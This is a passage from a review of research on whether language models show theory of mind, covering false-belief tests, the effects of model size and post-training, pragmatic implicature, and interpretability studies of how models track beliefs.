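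Those figures describe the hardest stories the program could find, so they don't estimate how often the models fail on ordinary ones. Not all the errors are about minds, either. Sclar and colleagues attribute the errors partly to poor state tracking, and a model that loses track of where the wine is will also be wrong about where David thinks it is. They add that written examples of people reasoning through someone else's beliefs are hard to find. This seems to conflict with Kosinski's premise that language is full of useful material. Both could be right, though, because novelists often report what a character believes without explaining how anyone could have worked it out.

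SimpleToM, another test from 2024, measures separately whether a model can identify what someone believes and whether it can predict what they will do. Some models stated a character's belief correctly but mispredicted the action. In the wine story, such a model would answer that David thinks the wine is in the garage, then predict that he will look in the fridge. A system that used beliefs to predict behaviour, as people who mentalize do, should not get the belief right and the action wrong.

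### How far the old failures still apply

Newer assistants have replaced all the models that failed these tests, but the old results remain the standard examples. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review from July 2026, uses Ullman's results for GPT-3.5 to illustrate these failures, and Sahin and colleagues use the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Neither source includes transparent-bag test results for an assistant from late 2025 or 2026.

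It is not known whether the leading assistants still tend to assume a false belief, and the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't show whether they do. The closest evidence comes from smaller models with published parameters. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 of them, including the recent OLMo 3, and found that larger models did better when the character missed the move but worse when the character saw it. The tendency had therefore not disappeared with size in those models.

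Answering Ullman's original stories correctly would no longer prove much either. In an informal comparison in a forum post, *A T-o-M test*, Claude 3 Opus correctly answered "popcorn" for the transparent bag, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 answered "chocolate". But the story had been online for some time by then, so Claude 3 Opus might have learned from it. Ullman foresaw this and apologised in a footnote for probably spoiling the test for future researchers.

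### What published stories can explain

Psychologists have published the Maxi story and variations on it for forty years, so models' training data certainly includes some of them. But recall cannot explain most of the scores. Kosinski used new stories, which a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis had written before the models' training data ended. Street and colleagues also wrote their own stories. Strachan and colleagues added new items to the published tests and found that GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the published ones.

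A model could instead have learned the outline of such stories. Shapira and colleagues point out that a story about a mislabelled bottle of beer and one about a mislabelled hard drive of audio files differ only in their nouns. A model that had learned the outline would do well on both, and would go wrong when a detail such as a clear plastic container changed the answer but not the outline. GPT-3.5 showed this pattern. But GPT-4 passed most of Kosinski's controls, which also change the answer while keeping most of the outline, so it must have been using more than the outline.

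Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, raise the further possibility that developers deliberately trained models on theory-of-mind tasks. They suggest that a model would reveal such training if it attributed false beliefs even to people who can see into a transparent container. But ordinary pretraining on stories about mistaken people could teach the same habit. Their other proposal, to write tests whose whole structure differs from anything in the literature, is more useful.

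Outsiders can hardly check whether a closed model saw these tests in training, as Trott and colleagues note, because the companies don't release the training data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the open training data for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and found none of the 192 test passages they used. Such a search can rule out copies of the test, but the models may still have trained on thousands of similar stories.

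### Answers or computations

Part of the disagreement is about standards and would remain even if everyone had the same data. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* distinguishes between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them. By the first standard, a model that fails the transparent-bag item loses one mark. By the second, a single failure can be more informative than a hundred passes, because it shows what procedure the model was using. Kosinski mostly argues from the first standard and Ullman from the second.

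If we judge an ability by how the answers are produced, a test can be valid for children but not for models. Ullman points out that we respond differently to a person who says "have a nice day" than to a sensor-triggered recording of the same words, because we know how each was produced. Street and colleagues accept that the mechanism matters, but warn against denying that a model has an ability just because its method differs from ours. They require the method to be general and robust.

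Robustness is hard to judge because people also fail some of the altered stories. Ullman assumed that the changes shouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues gave such stories to GPT models and 757 people. The models did badly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. They may have expected the familiar plot or not thought about what a person can see through glass, and Strachan and colleagues could not tell which. Since these people presumably had a theory of mind, a wrong answer to an altered story is weak evidence that a model or a person lacks one. Comparing which stories models and people get wrong would be more informative than comparing their total scores.

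### Why these scores say little about text alone

Kosinski proposed that theory of mind emerged from learning to predict language, but GPT-4, the only model to do well in that study, had also been through post-training. Street and colleagues' results suggest that post-training can make a large difference. PaLM and Flan-PaLM have the same size and pretraining, and differ only in that Google trained Flan-PaLM further to follow instructions. PaLM scored 59% and Flan-PaLM 84%. The extra training may have taught Flan-PaLM something about minds, or only how to answer true-or-false questions. PaLM also scored only 60% on the factual statements, which fits the second explanation.

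Post-training can also hide an ability, as may have happened when GPT-4 declined to answer whether Lisa knew about the curtains. So an assistant's score, high or low, doesn't show whether text prediction taught the ability.

GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, and Street and colleagues wonder whether this helped it with details such as a raised eyebrow. Many newer assistants also learn from using tools, which lets them observe the results of their actions. A perfect score from such an assistant would therefore not contradict Bender and Koller's argument. Testing that argument requires base models that have learned only from text.

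## False-belief tests on models trained only on text, and the effect of later training

Four studies have given the same set of false-belief stories to language models, many of them base models, so their results are easier to compare than the scores of released assistants. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced the stories, including the one about David's wine, to find out how much of people's ability to follow beliefs a program could learn from language alone.

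### One story in four versions

Another story in the set is about a man called Sean and his book. Slightly shortened, its four main versions are:

| Version | Story | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, explicit cue | Sean puts his book in the box and takes a sweater from the basket. Anna comes in. Sean goes to the kitchen for food. While he is out, Anna moves the book to the basket. Sean returns to read some more. "Sean thinks the book is in the" | box |
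| False belief, implicit cue | The same, up to the last sentence. "Sean goes to get the book from the" | box |
| True belief, explicit cue | Sean puts his book in the box and takes a sweater from the basket. Anna comes in. Sean watches her move the book to the basket, then goes to the kitchen for food. Sean returns to read some more. "Sean thinks the book is in the" | basket |
| True belief, implicit cue | The same, up to the last sentence. "Sean goes to get the book from the" | basket |

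The sweater is included so that the story mentions the basket as often as the box, and the 192 passages also vary which place comes first. This balancing turned out to be necessary, because the model in the 2022 study was more likely to name the object's original place when the story mentioned that place first.

Trott and colleagues paid 1,156 people a dollar each to read one passage and type the missing word. They kept 613 of them, and most of the others had failed a check that asked where the object was at the start and at the end. Of those 613, 82.7% answered correctly, and later studies use this figure as the human level. Accuracy was only 73.1% among everyone who typed one of the object's two locations, including those who failed the check. But three quarters of the wrong answers to the check named neither location, which suggests that many of these people weren't paying attention, so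 82.7% is probably the better estimate, though it describes careful readers.

The language model, text-davinci-002, was right 74.5% of the time. OpenAI had made it by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions. Trott and colleagues had avoided models trained on human feedback because feedback adds information beyond the statistics of language, but training on instructions raises a similar problem. They also tested the original base model, davinci. When each model wrote its most probable next word, davinci named the right place in 60.4% of the passages and text-davinci-002 in 73.4%. Later training may therefore explain much of the success that seemed to come from exposure to language.

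### Forty-one models and the human lead

In 2026 Trott and colleagues repeated the test on 41 models with published parameters, 20 of which were base models. They called a model sensitive to the character's knowledge if it gave the original place reliably higher log-odds when the character had missed the move than when the character had seen it. Fourteen of the 41 met this standard. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best was 74.5%. The base version of OLMo 2 13B and its post-trained versions were among the top performers, so a base model can do about as well as text-davinci-002 did.

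Being sensitive in this sense is easier than answering correctly. Suppose a model gives the box a 10% chance when Sean saw the move and a 30% chance when he missed it, and gives the basket the rest. Its probabilities depend on what Sean saw, but it still gets every false-belief story wrong.

Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but size does not guarantee success. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%.

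Trott and colleagues also asked whether a model's probabilities could account for the way people's answers depend on what the character saw. They predicted each person's answer with an equation of roughly this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·L + c·K + other terms

Here p is the probability that a person names the original place, L is the language model's log-odds for the same passage, and K is 1 if the character missed the move and 0 if he saw it. The other terms account for the wording of the last sentence, the order of the places and differences between scenarios. If the language model had picked up everything about the character's knowledge that influences people's answers, K would add no information to L, and c would be close to zero.

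To test this, they fitted the equation with and without K and compared how well each version predicted people's answers. If K added nothing, the statistic for this comparison would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20. It was between 123.6 and 195.4 for all 41 models, so none could account for the human effect. A post-trained version of OLMo 2 13B matched people most closely, and its log-odds explained 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

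This is clear evidence that people respond more strongly than these models to what a character saw. It's weaker evidence that people rely on something that can't be learned from text, because the sample didn't include the most capable models, and accuracy was still rising with size. Trott and colleagues mention grounding, social interaction and innate constraints as possible reasons for the gap, but they can't distinguish between them with their data.

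### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

If Marta tells a friend that David thinks the shop is open, the friend may suspect that it is shut. If Marta were sure it was open, she would normally say that David *knows* it is, so her choice of "thinks" hints that she is unsure or disagrees. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. They call "think" a non-factive verb because using it doesn't commit the speaker to the truth of what follows.

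This hint makes the box, where the book no longer is, a more natural way to complete "Sean thinks the book is in the", even when Sean watched Anna move the book. In the human data, the odds of naming the original place were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after an action. The size of this effect varied widely across models, and the human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect.

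So these models learned to respond as strongly as people do to the verb, but not to the events of the story. Trott and colleagues suggest that the verb is easier to learn from because its hint is largely a convention about one word. If "thinks" often introduces false claims, a model can learn the association, as long as it also keeps track of which claims are true. To work out what Sean knows, however, it has to combine several events and keep track of who was in the room for each.

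The implicit wording may have the opposite bias. When a writer says that somebody goes to get wine from the garage, the wine is usually there. "Goes to get" may therefore favour the object's real location, which is right in the true-belief stories and wrong in the false-belief ones. If so, false-belief scores overstate a model's ability when the wording uses "thinks" and understate it when the wording uses an action. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed a model's internal activity along a direction associated with "thinks", and its answers mostly shifted as expected, which is further evidence that the verb influences them.

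### True beliefs get harder as models grow

The effect of the verb is clearest in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main phase of pretraining. Each percentage is based on 48 passages.

| Parameters | False belief, implicit | False belief, explicit | True belief, implicit | True belief, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
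| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

The 13B model almost always named the original location after "thinks", whatever the character had seen. It would have looked nearly perfect on a test that included only false beliefs and that word, but it was right in only 9 of the 48 control stories with the same wording. With the implicit wording, the 7B model almost always named the real location, so it got every true-belief story right and all but two of the false-belief stories wrong.

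A model with low accuracy in one column may still take account of what the character saw but have a strong general preference for one of the places. In the table, the 13B model with the implicit cue named the original place in 54.2% of the false-belief stories and 10.4% of the true-belief ones, a difference of 44 percentage points. The difference would be about zero for a model that ignored the character's knowledge and 100 for one that always answered correctly.

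| Parameters | Difference with the implicit cue | Difference with the explicit cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 points | 4 points |
| 7 billion | 4 points | 25 points |
| 13 billion | 44 points | 13 points |
| 32 billion | 58 points | 33 points |

The careful readers in the 2022 study were 82.7% accurate, which corresponds to a difference of about 65 points over both wordings. The 32B model comes fairly close to this with the implicit cue but not with the explicit one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. That seems too strict, because adults also found the true-belief stories somewhat harder. But the asymmetry is much larger in the models, and an ability that appears or disappears when one verb changes isn't very robust.

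The studies also disagree on whether the 13B or 32B model does better, and the reason is unresolved. The row averages in the first table are 64% for the 13B model and 73% for the 32B model, but Trott and colleagues found that 13B was the best model in their sample, which included the 32B version. Trott and colleagues tested the finished base models, after the middle phase of training, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change in that phase. The studies also calculate a word's probability slightly differently. Trott and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues correct for the chance that the tokens are the start of a longer word. Such details may affect how models with similar scores are ranked.

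### What a model learns first

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used published training snapshots of OLMo 2 to compare when the model improved on the false-belief stories and on BLiMP, a grammar test made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences. The 7B model scored above 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens, but did better than chance on the false-belief task only after 12.5%. The grammar clearly came first, but it's hard to say by how much because the reported figures are inconsistent. The researchers describe the false-belief task as taking about 25 times longer, but the percentages imply 250 times, and the token counts in their appendix, 25 billion and 300 billion, imply 12 times.

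Grammar scores also remained stable once the model reached them, while its false-belief scores kept fluctuating. If mentalizing-like behaviour simply followed from knowing the language well, we would expect it to appear sooner and fluctuate less.

Rivière and colleagues studied the roles of size and training data by comparing OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of base models. Pythia 12B had processed 299 billion tokens and stayed at chance overall. OLMo 2 1B had processed 4 trillion and also made little progress. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, which combined more parameters with trillions of tokens, improved, towards the end of the main phase of training. The two families were also trained on different collections of text, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the difference. The models that improved needed far more language than a child hears.

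Near the end of training, the 13B model's accuracy on false beliefs with the implicit cue jumped above chance, just as its accuracy on true beliefs with the explicit cue dropped below it. A single shift towards naming the original place, whether or not the character had seen the move, could explain part of both changes. It can't explain everything, because after an implicit cue the final model still named the original place far more often if the character had missed the move. Someone who saw only the rising false-belief score could easily mistake it for a new ability.

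To reason about David's belief, a model presumably has to track the facts too. Rivière and colleagues tested this with 768 more passages, which ended with statements about where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in its first location and who moved it to the second. OLMo 2 13B did better on the statements about locations than on false beliefs, and generally learned to complete them before it improved on false beliefs. This order makes sense, because tracking the wine should be easier than tracking what David believes about it. The model also learned to name the person who moved the object.

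But the model could not reliably identify who had put the object in its original place. In the wine story, the correct answer would be David, but the model tended to answer "Marta". Rewording the statements so that they differed by only one word did not remove this tendency. The mistake is odd because the model often predicts correctly where David will look, and David's belief depends on his having put the wine in the garage.

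OLMo 2 13B also made errors about Marta's beliefs. She moved the wine to the fridge herself, so she knows where it is in every version. Yet given "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model on average gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. The explicit wording raised the odds of the garage about ninefold. David's absence during the move raised them about two and a half times, although it doesn't affect what Marta knows. GPT-3.5 had made a similar error in Ullman's story about the cat.

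The errors about Marta are some of the strongest evidence that the 13B model doesn't keep a separate record of each character's beliefs. It seems more likely that the model links "thinks", somebody's absence and an object's old location, without reliably tracking who was absent. But a model that could represent beliefs would make some of the same mistakes if it confused two characters' names, and the test doesn't rule this out.

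### Two different scores for the same model

Rivière and colleagues report that OLMo 2 13B answered correctly on 29.5% of the false-belief stories with the implicit cue, compared with 54.2% in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' table. Most of the difference arises because the 29.5% is an average over many points in the main training phase, while the 54.2% comes from the last one. Rivière and colleagues chose more closely spaced points early in training, so the average gives a lot of weight to the early stages. They note that the final version of the model did slightly better than chance, which agrees with the 54.2%.

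For the 7B model, the average is misleading in the other direction. It averaged 28.4% on the same stories, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found only 4.2% at the end. The 13B model had nearly the same average but finished well above it.

The learning curves in the two studies aren't directly comparable either. Rivière and colleagues score each passage separately. Kouwenhoven and colleagues count a passage as correct in their curves only if the model gets both the implicit and explicit versions right. Random guessing would score 25% instead of 50% under this rule, and a model that changed its answer because of the verb "thinks" would get no credit. The stricter rule is a better test of whether a model follows the story, but it makes progress look slower.

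### Does post-training act like a cooperative partner?

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, proposed that instruction-tuning acts on models like the cooperative pressure of human conversation. A model that learned to coordinate with a user's perspective might then do better on tests about other people's perspectives too.

The researchers tested 11 models and 73 children aged 7 to 10 on false beliefs, lies and sarcasm in short stories, and beliefs nested inside other beliefs. Averaged over all the tests, several large instruction-tuned models did as well as the children, but no base model did. The base models fell short even though the researchers gave them the correct answer to the question about a character's action before asking them to explain the action.

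But the base and instruction-tuned models also differed in other ways, including size and developer, and van Duijn and colleagues suspected that long prompts hurt the base models' performance. On the simplest false-belief test, three of the four base models scored higher than the younger children, whose scores were low partly because they had to type and explain their answers. Van Duijn and colleagues also cite evidence that models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining and that instruction-tuning trains them to apply those abilities. On that view, a base model's low score may only mean that it didn't answer in the right form.

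Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, tested the proposal by comparing base and post-trained versions of the same models. The instruction-tuned versions did better overall, with the odds of a correct answer about 1.4 times as high. The base models were weak on false beliefs with the implicit cue, and the instruction-tuned versions were less so. Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B also improved markedly on those stories after post-training but changed little on the explicit ones. The cooperation proposal would predict this, because in the implicit-cue stories the verb doesn't help and the model has to use what the character missed.

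The results for true beliefs fit the proposal less well. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization helped the smaller models with false beliefs and made the least difference to the 32B model. The same training did little for true beliefs and clearly made the 32B model worse at them. A cooperative partner has to recognise what the other person knows as well as what they don't, so training that taught perspective-taking should help with both. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the 32B model may have learned the outline of false-belief stories so well that it ignored details that should have changed its answer.

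Versions trained for step-by-step reasoning had a similar problem. They did better than base models overall, but reasoning training lowered their performance on false beliefs with the implicit cue and on true beliefs. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored every model by its next-word probabilities, so the reasoning models couldn't write out their reasoning before answering. They might have done better if they could have, since they were trained to work that way.

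Trott and colleagues found no reliable benefit from instruction-tuning after accounting for model size and training data. Unfamiliar formatting doesn't explain this result. When they rephrased the passages as questions in the format each assistant had been trained on, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

### Better readers, worse predictions

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared five base models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. They used multiple-choice questions from existing tests, some about facts in a story, such as where a stethoscope had been at the start, and others about people from whom someone had withheld information. In one of these, Lisa buys a herbal tea for insomnia that contains a poison the company hasn't put on the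 label. The model has to say what she will probably do with the tea, and the right answer is that she will drink it.

The scores below are the average share of probability that a model gave to the correct option out of two, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Facts, base | Facts, post-trained | Deceived people, base | Deceived people, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
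| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Every post-trained model was better than its base version at the factual questions and worse at predicting what the deceived person would do. Part of the gain on facts may be due to the format, since choosing between A and B is more like post-training tasks than ordinary text, but the format can't explain the decline. The decline may have occurred because the wrong answer in the tea story, returning the tea and reporting the company, is also the responsible one. Post-training that encourages responsible advice might make such answers more likely even when the question is about what an uninformed customer will do. But most of the base models already scored below 0.5, so post-training seems to have strengthened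 an existing error instead of creating it.

Developers could also train models directly on theory-of-mind questions. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that much of the available training material is easy to exploit, and that models can reach up to 99% accuracy on some tasks from misleading regularities alone. Questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable because a model can often answer them by tracking where things are. On four datasets chosen to avoid such shortcuts, reinforcement learning worked 7% better on average when the model wrote out its reasoning.

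*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning gave small models high scores on the kinds of test they had trained on, but little or no improvement on others. Models that had practised false-belief questions about a set of conversations were no better at a different type of question about the same conversations. Practice on one dataset alone lowered their scores on that type of question by 2.1%. Rewarding right answers about beliefs therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns anything general about them.

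### When people mean more than they say

Understanding a user often depends on implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the reply means no. Implicature is closer to communicative intent as Bender and Koller describe it, because the listener has to work out why the speaker mentioned gloves.

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 such exchanges. An answer counted as correct if the model gave a higher probability to the version that ended with the right "yes" or "no". People were right 86.2% of the time. Without examples, the best version of each base model scored between 51% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. BlenderBot, a fairly small model trained on dialogue, also did little better than guessing, at about 53%. Several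 models whose instruction-tuning had included a separate instruction for each example scored above 70%, and GPT-4 scored about 82%.

The best comparison was between two 52-billion-parameter Cohere models that differed only in instruction-tuning. Without examples in the prompt, they scored about the same, at 58.5% and 60.2%. With five examples, the base model scored 65.1% and the tuned one 75.4%. The examples seemed mainly to clarify the yes-or-no format, since the tuned model did just as well when their answers were random. Ruis and colleagues concluded that this kind of understanding had not yet arisen from pretraining alone, although they thought it might at a much larger scale.

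Newer base models have done better than GPT-3 despite being much smaller. When Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test without examples in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, the 7B, 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2 scored 71.7%, 70.5% and 75.5%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored 57.7%. The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.8%. So the low scores of early base models did not reflect a fixed limit on what pretraining can teach.

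Some of the improvement may come from text that resembles the test, or from the test itself, rather than from ordinary text. The finished OLMo 2 base models have been through the middle phase of training, which includes instruction data, and the exchanges in the test have been public since 2020.

### How much is left for feedback to explain

The first of these problems doesn't affect the results in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' table, because the models had not yet reached the middle phase. The 13B and 32B models' answers still depended on what a character had seen, so training to predict text is enough to produce some mentalizing-like behaviour. The errors about Marta suggest that the 13B model, at least, doesn't produce this behaviour by reliably tracking who believes what.

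The effect of feedback is harder to isolate because post-training combines several things. Supervised fine-tuning is more like extra reading than conversation, since nobody responds to what the model writes. Preference data add judgements of replies, so if cooperation is what matters, preference training should produce the largest gains. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that both stages helped the smaller OLMo 2 models with false beliefs, so part of the improvement can be explained without feedback.

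Yu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from preference training when models had to explain in their own words why a speaker had chosen one reply over another. For example, a coworker asked about going to the gym might answer plainly or with a joke. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored around 6 out of 10, and models after preference training generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, explanations written after preference training beat those from the previous stage 55% to 92% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning usually helped too, but the 32B base model beat its fine-tuned version in 57% of comparisons.

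GPT-4.1 graded these explanations using reference answers that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. Human raters mostly agreed with its grades on a sample. But preference training teaches a model to write the kind of answer that raters like, so it could raise these grades without making the model any better at working out what the speaker meant. Tests that compare the probabilities of two words avoid this problem, and post-training has produced smaller and less consistent gains on them.

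## How models compute answers about beliefs

A model could answer "garage" in the wine story in several ways. It might have memorised similar stories, or it might respond to a cue such as the word "thinks". It might keep general records of how things used to be and how they are now, which would work just as well for a question about an old map. Or it might have learned something specific to minds, such as that people go on believing what they last saw. These methods give the same answer on many stories, so it is hard to tell from test scores which one a model uses. Researchers have therefore started to examine the computation inside models, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommended.

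### Attention heads and activation patching

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in the text. The vectors pass through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final token determines the probabilities for the next token.

Components called attention heads move information between tokens. From each token's vector, a head computes three shorter ones, called the query (q), the key (k) and the value (v). At token i, the head compares the query with the key of every token up to that point, and gives token j the weight

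wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens up to i. The head then mixes the values in these proportions and adds the result to token i's vector. If there were only two tokens, with match scores of 3 and 0, their weights would be 95% and 5%, and the head would copy almost entirely from the first. Queries and keys thus determine where a head takes information from, and values determine what it copies.

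Activation patching tests whether a piece of a model's internal activity affects its answer. A researcher runs the model on two versions of the wine story, one in which David is out and one in which he watches, then repeats the first run with one attention head's output replaced by its output from the second. If the answer moves from "garage" towards "fridge", that head's output carries something the answer depends on. A probe can show only that information is present in a model, whereas patching can show that it affects the model's answer, which is the difference between Andreas's claims C1 and C2.

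### Two characters and two drinks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used patching to trace how Llama 3 70B Instruct processes short stories. In one story, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". The right answer for Bob is "unknown", unless the story says that he can see what Carla does.

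As the model processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. These marks are patterns of activity called ordering IDs. Bob, the jar and the beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.

The model uses the IDs in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, which works rather like a cloakroom. An attendant pins a number to a coat and gives the owner a ticket with the same number. The number on the coat is the address, the ticket is the pointer, and the coat is the payload. In a transformer, the pointer forms a head's query and the address forms the matching key, so the head copies the payload from the right token. The question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks:

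1. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup as an address. The payload beside them is the coffee's own ID, "second drink".
2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and their IDs reach the final token as pointers. They match the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
3. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches the same ID at the word "coffee", and the model retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

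A model processes a story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that labelling information for later use is therefore more practical than working out the answer to every possible question in advance, even if the model must then retrieve a number before the word. The same would be true of ordinary text, where almost any detail may matter later.

The best evidence for the ID comes from a swap with a second story. In that story, Carla fills her cup before Bob fills his jar, and both drinks are new. Carla's is tea, so the model answers "tea" to the same question. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final token from this run into the run that had given "coffee". Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases tested. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which neither run had given. Carla's drink came first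 in the second story, so the copied vector carried "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. If the vector had already contained the word "tea", or if the model had been repeating a memorised ending, this swap should not have produced "beer".

A third lookback handles who can see whom. If a story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer about his belief changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues copied activity from such a story into one where Bob couldn't see her. Copying it in layers 10 to 23 at the sentence about visibility changed the answer, as did copying it after layer 31 at the question and answer tokens. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied activity at both places. A lookback would produce this gap, because replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. The payload that the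 model retrieves is probably the ID of the character Bob can see, but this can't be confirmed from stories with only two characters.

These stories are easier than the wine story in some ways. Each container only ever holds one drink, so the characters are either informed or ignorant, and nobody has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a collection that does include false beliefs. The simpler stories also state who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to infer it from somebody leaving the room. The analysis covers only stories that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't explain the model's failures.

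### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A photograph has no mind, but it can be out of date, as a belief can. If someone photographs a food truck and the truck then moves, the picture still shows the old location. Sahin and colleagues compared how models handle outdated beliefs, outdated photographs and copied lists in the programming language Python.

| Task | Outdated version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
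| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice would look on Elm Avenue. | Alice watches Bob move the truck before she drives away. She would look on Juniper Lane. |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before Bob moves the truck. It shows Elm Avenue. | The photographer takes the picture after the move. It shows Juniper Lane. |
| Python | "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of list a. When an item in a changes, b keeps the old item. | "b = a" makes b a second name for the same list. When an item in a changes, b has the new item. |

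Researchers patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one at a time, at the final token. In some pairs of prompts, a character's belief was outdated in one prompt and accurate in the other, but the locations were chosen so that the correct answer stayed the same. Heads that mattered for these pairs responded to a mismatch between the belief and the world. Other pairs changed the answer but not whether the belief was accurate, which identified the heads that retrieve the answer.

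The two groups overlapped little. The mismatch heads were mostly in layers 29 to 35 and the retrieval heads in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.26. When both the status and the answer changed, the effect of patching each head was close to the sum of its two separate effects (r = 0.98). A second model, Gemma 2 27B, showed the same pattern.

The mismatch heads were much the same in all three tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects had a correlation of 0.90 for beliefs and Python, 0.85 for photographs and Python, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. The effects for beliefs were closer to those for Python than to those for photographs, which is odd because the belief and photograph prompts share most of their wording. Similar vocabulary can't explain the overlap with Python.

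A high correlation means that the same heads matter to a similar degree in each task, but they could still do different jobs. Sahin and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of activity while the model runs. For 22 mismatch heads, they calculated the average difference in activity between outdated and updated prompts in one task, then added it in another. On belief prompts, the pattern from beliefs raised the log-odds of the alternative answer by 20.9 more than a random pattern of the same size did. The pattern from photographs raised them by 23.2 more, and the pattern from Python by 15.6 more, which multiplies the odds by about six million.

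Steering transferred less well in the other directions. On photograph prompts, the belief pattern had 68% of the effect of the photograph pattern, and the Python pattern had 23%. On Python prompts, the belief pattern had 36% of the effect of the Python pattern, and the photograph pattern had 39%. So the tasks share a component, but each probably also involves something the others don't.

Sahin and colleagues also changed the mismatch signal just before most of the retrieval heads. Removing it from false-belief stories made those heads attend more to the truck's current location than to the old one, and adding it to true-belief stories had the reverse effect. Removing the signal lowered accuracy on false beliefs only from 96.9% to 94.2%, no more than a random change would typically cause, while adding it lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 92.9% to 64.4%. The signal evidently helps direct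 the retrieval heads, but the model has other ways to reach the old location.

In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location always comes first, so a head that seems to detect a mismatch might only be tracking the order of mention. The Python prompts varied position separately, and the heads' activity in those prompts matched the difference between copying an object and giving it a second name much better than it matched position.

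Together with the "beer" result, these findings count strongly against pure memorisation in the cases tested. Memorised stories about people who leave rooms would not help a model with Python lists. Sahin and colleagues say the models might still use a very abstract template, because all their prompts have the same simple structure. They also caution that failing to find a circuit specific to beliefs doesn't show that none exists.

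### The "think" direction

General bookkeeping doesn't explain why one verb can change so many answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked for the verb's effect inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a model whose answers differed sharply between explicit and implicit cues. For each passage, they took the model's activity at the final token of the explicit version and subtracted its activity at the final token of the implicit version, in layers 8 to 16. They call the average difference the "think" direction. They tested each of the 12 scenarios with a direction calculated from the other 11, so that details of a story couldn't leak into its own test.

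They then added or subtracted this direction while the model processed the stories. It worked best in layers 10 to 12:

| Stories | Effect on accuracy of adding "think" | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit cue | rose | fell |
| False belief, explicit cue | fell | fell |
| True belief, implicit cue | fell | rose |
| True belief, explicit cue | little change | rose |

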